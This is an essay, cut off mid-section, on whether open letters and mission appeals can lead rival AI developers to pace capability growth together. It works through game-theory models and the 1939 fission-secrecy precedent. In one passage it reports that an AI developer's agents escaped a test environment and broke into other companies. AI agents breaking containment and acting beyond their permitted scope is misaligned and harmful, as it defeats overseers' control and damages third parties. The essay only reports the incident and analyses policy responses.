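# Cooperation between AI developers as a safety strategy: when open letters and appeals to a rival's mission change behaviour

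## What developers ask of each other, and what counts as a change in behaviour

Cooperation between AI developers is a proposed way to make advanced AI safer. Competing companies would share safety research, agree on common standards or slow down together, so that none loses ground by being careful. Governments could compel some of this. In the meantime, people make requests. A chief executive publishes an essay for other chief executives, staff at several companies sign a joint letter, or an outside group reminds a company of what it once promised.

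Most of these requests concern a small group of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Outside China the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They release many of their models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

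### Why the developers say they are racing

The technology writer M.G. Siegler remarked in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the companies do not much like to use the word "race" in public, but their staff describe one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. American developers also fear that China would take the lead if they held back, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Investors add to the pressure. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above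 a trillion dollars. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the rivalry between those two companies brought on the boom in generative AI sooner.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained how such a race can damage safety. Suppose one company moves money and people out of safety testing to develop faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to make the same cut. If this race to the bottom goes far enough, even the winner barely gains from winning, despite all the advantages of being first. This can happen even if no company wants it, as long as each expects the others to cut.

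### Self-improving AI and the idea of pacing

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase more strictly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, a point the company said it had not reached. Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that Anthropic had reported "early signs" of the process a month earlier, by which it meant only that AI was speeding up AI research. The looser sense is more useful for following what the companies do, because it allows for degrees. "Full" recursive self-improvement is the end point, where people no longer take part.

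The partial automation of AI development is well under way. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' work for every working day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), although people still set the research priorities.

If better models speed up research, a company a few months ahead may extend its lead, and one that holds back may never catch up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd. Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the company's share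 prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

Several of these companies now favour pacing as a remedy, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the word this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to align their models (make their aims and conduct match what people intend) and outside evaluators to confirm it.

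The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled pacing mathematically in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, a "safety threshold" rises at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than companies' top speed of development. Disaster is possible only while the most capable AI model is above the threshold. Companies that pace race up to the threshold and then let capability grow at rate *g*. No instrument measures such a threshold in real life, so developers who want to pace together first have to agree on what to measure.

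### Kinds of appeal

A cooperative appeal is a public or private request that rival developers act together or match one another's steps for safety. Appeals differ in who makes them, whom they address and what they ask for.

An executive's appeal is worth answering because an executive can commit a company, but rivals will look for the commercial motive behind it. Although employees cannot make such commitments, they know what happens inside the company and are hard to replace. Former employees can speak more freely, but they no longer see current work. Outsiders, such as academics and campaign groups, have no product to sell and usually no leverage over the company.

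A developer can appeal to a rival's staff, including people the rival hopes to hire, as well as to its leadership. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

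Other appeals go to government, which can make every company act at once so that none has to fear acting alone. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. He also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in. A single text can therefore address several audiences, though some may reject it. China called the American companies' talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

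What the appeals ask for falls roughly into four groups, from light to heavy:

- **Share safety research.** This is the remedy proposed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). It looks cheap, but Pachocki pointed out that progress on safety has tended to come tangled up with general progress. One technique for making models behave as people wish, training them on human feedback, was also key to building the first AI assistants. A company that gives away its safety methods may give away some of its lead.
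- **Test each other's models.** A company has to let a competitor examine its product and perhaps publish the faults.
- **Adopt common standards.** Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from across the industry, as Siegler reported. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it.
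- **Slow down.** Here the company gives up some of the very thing it competes for. Competitors who agree on this may also run into legal trouble, and Amodei expected some forms of coordination to need government support.

### Appeals to a company's own mission

A mission appeal is a cooperative appeal based on the stated purpose or promises of the company it addresses. The speaker only has to show that the company has already said it cares about safety, not persuade it to care.

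Several frontier developers have stated public missions that critics can quote back to them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its charter, it said its primary duty is to humanity, warned of a competitive race that leaves too little time for safety precautions, and promised to assist a safer rival under certain conditions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), that purpose concerns the responsible development of advanced AI. Amodei wrote that the company's founders meant to reduce the risk from everyone's models as well as their own through a "Race to the Top", his name for setting safety practices that rivals then feel pressure to copy. Google DeepMind describes its work as building AI responsibly to benefit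 humanity. Meta grew out of a social network, so its founding purpose gives rivals much less to quote.

Companies can rewrite their missions, though. Catherina Gioino of Fortune compared nine years of OpenAI's tax filings in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 dropped "safely". OpenAI replied that the new words served the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argued that it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't explicitly mention it.

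The law still gives some weight to appeals to a developer's mission. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured 20 concessions. The most important, in the view of the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), obliges directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. Directors therefore cannot cite shareholders' returns as a reason to refuse a safety request. However, the mission they must consider is now the shorter version, which omits the word "safely".

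These missions can also justify speed. In the same charter, OpenAI reasoned that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AI's effect on society. Amodei similarly admitted that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. So a developer can sincerely answer a mission appeal by saying that it can protect the public only if it leads. Quoting the mission does not refute that. Whoever makes the appeal has to show that the step they are asking for would serve the mission better than staying ahead would.

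### Five degrees of response

The scale below ranks a company's possible responses to an appeal from weakest to strongest, starting with a friendly sentence and ending with a lasting sacrifice.

| Response | What the developer does | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Says in public that it agrees | It has given up nothing |
| Specific promise | Names the step, when it applies and who judges whether it kept its word | The condition may never arise |
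| Costly action | Gives up time, revenue, staff or competitive position | It may recover the loss elsewhere |
| Verifiable action | Lets outsiders confirm what it did | The outsiders may see only part |
| Sustained action | Keeps going when a rival gains or investors object | Stronger pressure may come later |

The steps do not always happen in this order. A company can let outsiders inspect a measure that requires little sacrifice, or make a large sacrifice that nobody outside can confirm.

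Endorsements are common. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin. Promises take more work because their value depends on the details. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that a credible pause also requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Until someone settles those points, a company can keep such a promise without changing its behaviour.

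How much a developer gives up by changing its behaviour also needs checking, and OpenAI supplied an unusually frank example. In August 2026 it placed new security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced class of models. Over the following week, Astra's computing power for one type of training fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction was real, but total computing power for that type of training hardly changed, so anyone who counted only the Astra figure would have greatly overestimated how much the company had slowed down.

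Outsiders need a way to see whether a developer has changed its behaviour. Anthropic observed that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. One proposed solution is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer.

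The last step on the scale exists because developers have not always kept their promises under competition. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy. According to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a reasonable argument about strategy, but a rival would most want to know whether the commitment holds when competitors are doing exactly that.

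### Did the appeal cause the action?

A company that acts after an appeal may be acting for unrelated reasons. Timing is the easiest evidence to check but the weakest, because a step announced the day after an open letter may have been in preparation for months. It is stronger evidence if the company cites the appeal, but executives may credit an appeal that makes them look principled and not mention one from a competitor. Sometimes the company helps to write the appeal it receives. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording of the July staff statement. OpenAI's later support for the statement is therefore poor evidence that it persuaded the company.

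A developer may also change its behaviour because of an incident, a law or commercial interest, rather than because of an appeal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei later gave the same incident as one of his two reasons for calling on the industry to slow down. An incident like this can prompt both an appeal and a change in behaviour, which makes the appeal look more effective than it was. A coming law has a similar effect, because a company that expects a rule may adopt it early and present this as goodwill.

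Commercial interest is harder to judge. The critic Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares. A leader may well like a slowdown that preserves its lead. But AI companies' shares fell in the week after the call, according to Martin, so restraint had a financial cost. Cost therefore belongs in the test of cause as well as on the scale of response. A company might have taken a costless step anyway, but something must have outweighed the loss if it took a costly one, which makes the appeal a more plausible explanation.

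An invented example shows how the scale and the test work together. Alder and Birch sell competing AI models. In March, Alder's chief executive publishes an open letter asking Birch to give outside testers thirty days with every new model before release. She quotes Birch's founding promise to put public safety before sales, which makes the letter a mission appeal from an executive to a rival's leaders for a common standard. Birch's chief executive replies the next morning that he agrees, which is an endorsement. In April he promises the thirty days for a model due in June and names the testers. When the model is ready in June, Birch holds it back, and some customers sign with Alder instead. This is a costly action, and it becomes verifiable when the testers publish their access dates. In October a third company releases a stronger model and Birch's investors demand a quick answer, but Birch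 still waits thirty days before releasing its next model.

Birch acted within three months of Alder's letter, cited it and lost sales. But in February one of Birch's models had leaked customers' records, and its largest customer, a bank, had demanded ten days of outside testing before it would renew its contract. The leak and the bank's demand can explain ten of the thirty days. The letter is the best explanation for the other twenty, unless a Birch planning document from before March already specifies thirty days.

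## How an appeal could change a race: the game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It distinguishes two things that Alder's letter might have changed in the invented example above: how Birch expected Alder to behave, and what Birch stood to gain from racing.

### A race in four numbers

Suppose Alder and Birch each choose once between pacing and racing, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. Alder scores each possible result, with higher scores being better. If both companies pace, Alder gets 10. If both race, it gets 4, because hurried safety work makes a disaster more likely. If Alder races alone, it takes Birch's customers but still faces some of that danger, and gets 7. If it paces alone, it loses the market and gets 0. Birch's scores are the same with the names swapped.

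Let *p* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch pacing. On average, pacing is then worth 10*p* to Alder, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 4. Pacing is worth more when 10*p* is greater than 3*p* + 4, which happens when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. The game has two equilibria, one where both companies pace and one where both race, and in either, neither company can do better by switching alone. Two companies can therefore stay stuck in a race that neither wants, and an appeal can get them out if both believe it.

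If the payoff of racing alone rises from 7 to 12, racing is worth 8*p* + 4, and pacing is better only if *p* is above 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer pacing together, for 10 each, to racing together, for 4 each. Trust does not change this, because a company certain that its rival will pace gets 12 by racing and only 10 by pacing.

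Axios described the AI companies' position in July 2026 as a "classic prisoner's dilemma". A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this. In its model, two sides can build superintelligent AI or hold off, and both get zero if neither builds. A side that builds alone gains *W* if it keeps the AI under control and loses *D* if it does not, which happens with probability *q*. When *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), building alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the race is an assurance game. When *q* is below that threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. For someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%.

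A reader of the post objected that a leader might value winning far more, since superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. That would extend the range in which the prisoner's dilemma applies. In the post's model, fear of losing to a rival increases the trust the two sides need but doesn't change which game they are in. If Alder scores pacing alone at −10 instead of 0, it must be 82% sure that Birch will pace too, rather than 57%.

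Some executives have described preferences that fit an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

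Which game the companies are playing may also depend on what they are asked to do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. If that is right, an appeal for a common testing standard could succeed with two companies that would ignore an appeal to slow down.

### What letters, promises and mission appeals change

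An open letter in which Alder announces that it will pace changes only Birch's belief about what Alder will do. In the assurance game, that may be enough. If Birch raises its estimate of the chance that Alder will pace from 50% to 60%, it switches from racing to pacing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same letter doesn't change Birch's choice, even if Birch fully believes it. A promise also works through belief, but it changes the payoffs too if Alder would lose a lot by breaking it.

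A mission appeal makes racing itself less attractive. Suppose that racing would break Birch's founding promise and lower its payoff by 3 points through lost staff, a damaged reputation and its leaders' guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch's payoff then falls from 12 to 9 if it races alone and from 4 to 1 if both race. Its expected payoff from racing is 8*p* + 1, where *p* is the probability it assigns to Alder pacing, so pacing is better once *p* is above 1/2.

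| Game | Both pace | Pace alone | Race alone | Both race | Belief needed to pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 | Above 57% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | None is enough |
| The same, with a mission cost of 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | Above 50% |

If the mission cost is 2 or less, Birch still races whatever it believes about Alder, and if it is more than 4, Birch paces whatever it believes. In between, the mission appeal turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and Birch still needs reassurance that Alder will pace too. Alder would therefore undermine its own appeal if it quoted Birch's charter while visibly racing.

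Birch can also interpret its mission in ways that weaken the appeal. It may feel no guilt about racing if its rival is racing too, which was roughly Kaplan's reason for dropping Anthropic's unilateral commitment. Birch then loses the 3 points only when it races alone, and it needs to be 80% sure that Alder will pace before it does the same. The threshold is also 80% if Birch sees both racing and falling behind as betrayals of its mission, and so scores pacing alone at −3.

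### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't change the payoffs or commit the sender to anything. Birch gains if Alder paces, whatever Birch intends to do. If Birch paces too, it gets 10 instead of 0, and if it races, it gets 7 instead of 4. An insincere Birch would therefore announce that it plans to pace just as readily as a sincere one, so Alder learns little from the announcement. Talk is more useful between companies that already trust each other's motives. If each knows that the other values mutual pacing most, they only have to agree on a date and a method, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

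A costly signal is an action that makes sense for a sincere company but not for an insincere one, so a sacrifice that both would make does not qualify. Suppose Alder cannot tell whether Birch would get 7 or 12 from racing alone. Birch gets 4 if Alder does not believe its announcement. If Alder believes it and paces, a Birch with the lower figure paces too and gets 10, a gain of 6, while a Birch with the higher figure races and gets 12, a gain of 8. The insincere company would give up more to be believed, so a large donation to safety research, for example, is weak evidence of Birch's plans.

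The burden has to fall mainly on a company that goes on to race. Admitting outside evaluators who would notice a secret training run does this, as does a deposit that Birch loses if it races. With a deposit of 3, even a Birch that would otherwise get 12 from racing alone gets only 9, so it does better to pace and get 10.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that breaking its word is impossible or would do it significant harm. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores having the United States deposit valuable resources with third parties and forfeit them if it broke a promise of restraint. According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today. A company could post a bond more easily than a government, but someone would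 still have to judge whether it had broken its word.

### Common knowledge and conditional promises

Two companies, Alder and Birch, may both be willing to pace themselves and still race. If Birch suspects that Alder doubts Birch's willingness, Birch expects Alder to race and so races too. A private note from Alder may not reassure Birch, because Birch can wonder whether Alder expects the note to be believed. A public statement that both sign creates common knowledge, since each company sees the other sign and knows that the other saw it sign. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, and that mistakenly believing that others don't share it can do damage.

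Companies can also make conditional promises, which take effect only if others join. Suppose Alder signs a promise to pace if Birch signs too. If Birch signs, both pace and Alder gets 10. If Birch refuses, the promise lapses and both race for 4, which Alder would have got anyway. Signing therefore cannot hurt Alder, whatever it believes about Birch. This holds even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, as long as both sides keep the agreement. In that game each would gain 2 by secretly breaking it, so the penalty for cheating must be greater than 2.

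Economists call such an arrangement an assurance contract. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where backers pay only if a project reaches its target. The paper suggests that future AI agents running companies could commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards, as long as others did the same. Human executives could sign a similar contract now, subject to competition law.

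The wording of the condition matters because if each company promises to slow down once it has seen the other slow down, neither goes first. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this temptation to wait and verify, using two companies that can each stop development for good. Each learns of the other's stop only after a delay and fears that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster comes. At medium trust, they may stop together or race forever, but neither is willing to stop first. If trust is high, a company does better by stopping first when its rival would otherwise be likely to keep developing.

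Faster detection can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each company gives the other only about an 8% chance of being the type that would ever stop. They can still stop together if news that one has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach the other. With a shorter delay, each loses little by waiting for proof, so it prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, and cooperation collapses. Cooperation returns only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units, because a company that stops first can then expect a quick response.

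### Small steps that invite a match

Alder can also start with a smaller step than full pacing. In 1962, during the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy of graduated reciprocation. One side announces a limited concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a deal, and invites the other to respond in kind. If the other side does, the next concession is larger. No single concession is big enough to leave the first side defenceless. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model resembles such a first step.

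A small step can be worthwhile when a large one is not. Suppose Alder thinks there is only a 30% chance that Birch will pace. In the assurance game, pacing is then worth 3 to Alder and racing 4.9. Now divide the race into ten equal stretches. Pacing for the first stretch lowers Alder's expected payoff by 0.19. If Birch matches it and both pace for the other nine, Alder gets 9 over those stretches instead of the 3.6 it would get if both raced. A 30% chance of gaining 5.4 is worth 1.62, much more than the 0.19 Alder gives up. However, small steps are easy to fake, because a Birch that plans to race in the final stretch still has good reason to match Alder in the early ones.

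Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to restraint with restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a repeated two-person race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but added to the player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

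Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often. Although the players were volunteers in a game rather than executives with investors, the results suggest that a struggling rival will be harder to win over than one that is level or ahead.

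*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a front-runner, which may pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analysed in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and only then do both pace. A leader that asks everyone to slow down at the same time, and so keeps its lead, asks more of its rivals than this strategy requires.

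### When knowing more about rivals is dangerous

Information about a rival has been helpful in most of these examples. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race in which it raises the danger. Their model has four main variables:

- ***n*** is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- ***c*** is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.
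- ***s*** is the level of safety precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- ***e*** is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds. At 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Cutting precautions lowers *s*, which improves a team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

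If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a level of precautions *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions and runs an 80% risk of disaster. A team that did not know its rival was so close would have less reason to cut its precautions so far.

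With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous, but when enmity is low and risk-taking matters much more than skill, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know everyone's capability and 78% if each knows only its own.

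Appeals could help in this model by reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They also acknowledged that secrecy can undermine trust, so their result is harder to use as an argument for hiding capabilities. The teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. When companies can respond, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy hinders pacing instead. So news of a narrow lead may provoke a rival when there is no agreement, but giving the same information to an evaluator could discourage cheating once an agreement exists.

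### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all affiliated with OpenAI in 2019, used a payoff table like Alder's to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. By cooperation they meant maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, which companies can do while still competing. The table below applies their factors to the original assurance game, in which Alder needs to be 57% sure that Birch will cooperate. It improves one payoff at a time by 2 points. Its examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of their paper.

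| Factor | Change in Alder's game | Belief needed to pace | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* itself rises | 57% | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | Both pace: 10 to 12 | 44% | Fraud specialists from different firms share methods |
| Low exposure | Pace alone: 0 to 2 | 40% | EU rules keep out electronics made with lead solder, so a rival that uses it is little threat |
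| Low advantage | Race alone: 7 to 5 | 44% | A USB connector that departs from the standard does not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | Both race: 4 to 2 | 40% | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry funded its own inspector |

Letters mostly affect trust between developers. Changing the other factors usually takes a new rule, a technical standard or fresh evidence about the danger, although an appeal can draw attention to existing evidence. The factors also reinforce each other. If Birch has more to gain from cooperating, Alder has better grounds to trust it, and if Alder shows that trust, Birch has a reason to trust Alder in return. OpenAI warned that the reverse can also happen, with one company's loss of trust leading others to stop cooperating.

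### Where the simple game is weakest

**More than two companies.** Alder needs much more confidence in each rival when it has several. Suppose it has four rivals that decide independently, and a single racing company is enough to spoil the benefits of pacing. Alder must then be about 87% sure that each rival will pace, compared with 57% when it has only one. With six rivals, the figure is 91%. A joint public commitment can lower this threshold because the companies' decisions are then no longer independent.

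Extra competitors can also make each company less careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With the same total resources split among more firms, the industry spent more on speed and the risk of catastrophe rose. Above a certain market size, firms raced even though they expected the result to be worse for them than nothing. The economists found that commitment devices, mergers and limits on resources could help in some circumstances.

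Cooperation is easier when the game is repeated, because a company that races now can expect its rival to retaliate later. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma both companies pace until one of them races, after which both race in every later round. The company that cheats gains 2 points once and then loses 6 in each later round. Cheating brings no net gain on average if the chance of another round is always at least 25%. If the rival takes an extra round to notice, that threshold rises to 50%. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) relies on the same logic in proposing a paid intermediary between developers, since those who tried to bypass it would risk exclusion from profitable deals later.

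Whether the threat works also depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, permanent pacing can be an equilibrium only if the paper's measure of disaster risk is at least 0.5, and permanent racing only if it is at most 1. Between those values, either can happen. When the measure is 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. Appeals could help most in that middle range, where the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

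Recursive self-improvement could remove the incentive to cooperate that comes from repeated interaction. Askell and her co-authors noted that very rapid progress may make AI development more like a single-round game. A company that believes one burst of racing will give it a permanent lead over its rivals has little reason to fear retaliation.

Alder and Birch may be playing different games if they disagree about the risk. Suppose both think disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, but Alder puts the probability of disaster at 20% and Birch puts it at 2%. The LessWrong post's formula then places Alder in an assurance game and Birch in a prisoner's dilemma. Alder's assurances cannot persuade Birch to cooperate, though evidence of danger might. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have each given probabilities of 10% or more, while Altman has said only that the figure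 is "not zero".

The game gives each company a single set of payoffs, although its leaders, staff, directors and investors may want different things. Investors who want to race can overrule a chief executive who would rather pace. The 3-point mission cost is also an average over many people's decisions, and it may be close to zero if unhappy employees stay. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield assumed that companies care only about profit, to examine a kind of worst case, but they did not think this was realistic and warned that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. If Birch's staff conclude that every developer will race regardless, they have less reason to resign if Birch races, so Birch loses less by racing.

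## Two precedents: nuclear fission in 1939 and recombinant DNA in 1974

Scientists asked rivals to hold back dangerous work long before AI companies did. In 1939 a few physicists failed to persuade others not to publish results about nuclear chain reactions. In 1974 a group of biologists asked others to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources, and largely succeeded.

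### Szilard's request and Joliot-Curie's refusal

In December 1938 researchers discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and moved to New York, had feared such a possibility since 1933. Spencer Weart recounted in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard had suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues thought the chain reaction he had in mind wouldn't work, and scientific secrecy was alien to them.

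On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing. This first appeal was tentative. Szilard said that the physicists had decided nothing and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission too, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

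Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi disliked secrecy, but he went along with most of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay their papers. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected the French to agree eventually to withhold their results, since the Americans could read them while keeping their own secret.

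On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a more definite plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results.

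The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless type of neutron emission. Joliot-Curie then cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". His team then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5.

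In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie wrote that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question. He added that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy fission could release, and called these his only reasons. Weart drew on the team's later recollections to add several more:

- Joliot-Curie believed in open science.
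- The team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.
- It feared losing credit to others, and with it the money to develop nuclear power.
- It doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as it knew, only two refugees were promoting.

The physicist Smyth gave a simpler explanation in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account. He thought Joliot-Curie had refused because the *Physical Review* printed one letter submitted before all the Americans had joined.

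Much of this fits an assurance game in which one side has too little confidence in the others. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem, although Columbia was the only other group doing a similar experiment. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have reassured them, but they also stood to gain money and prestige by publishing first, so reassurance might not have been enough.

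George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the *Physical Review* published the American papers. According to Weart, the second French paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

### How American journals came to withhold papers in 1940

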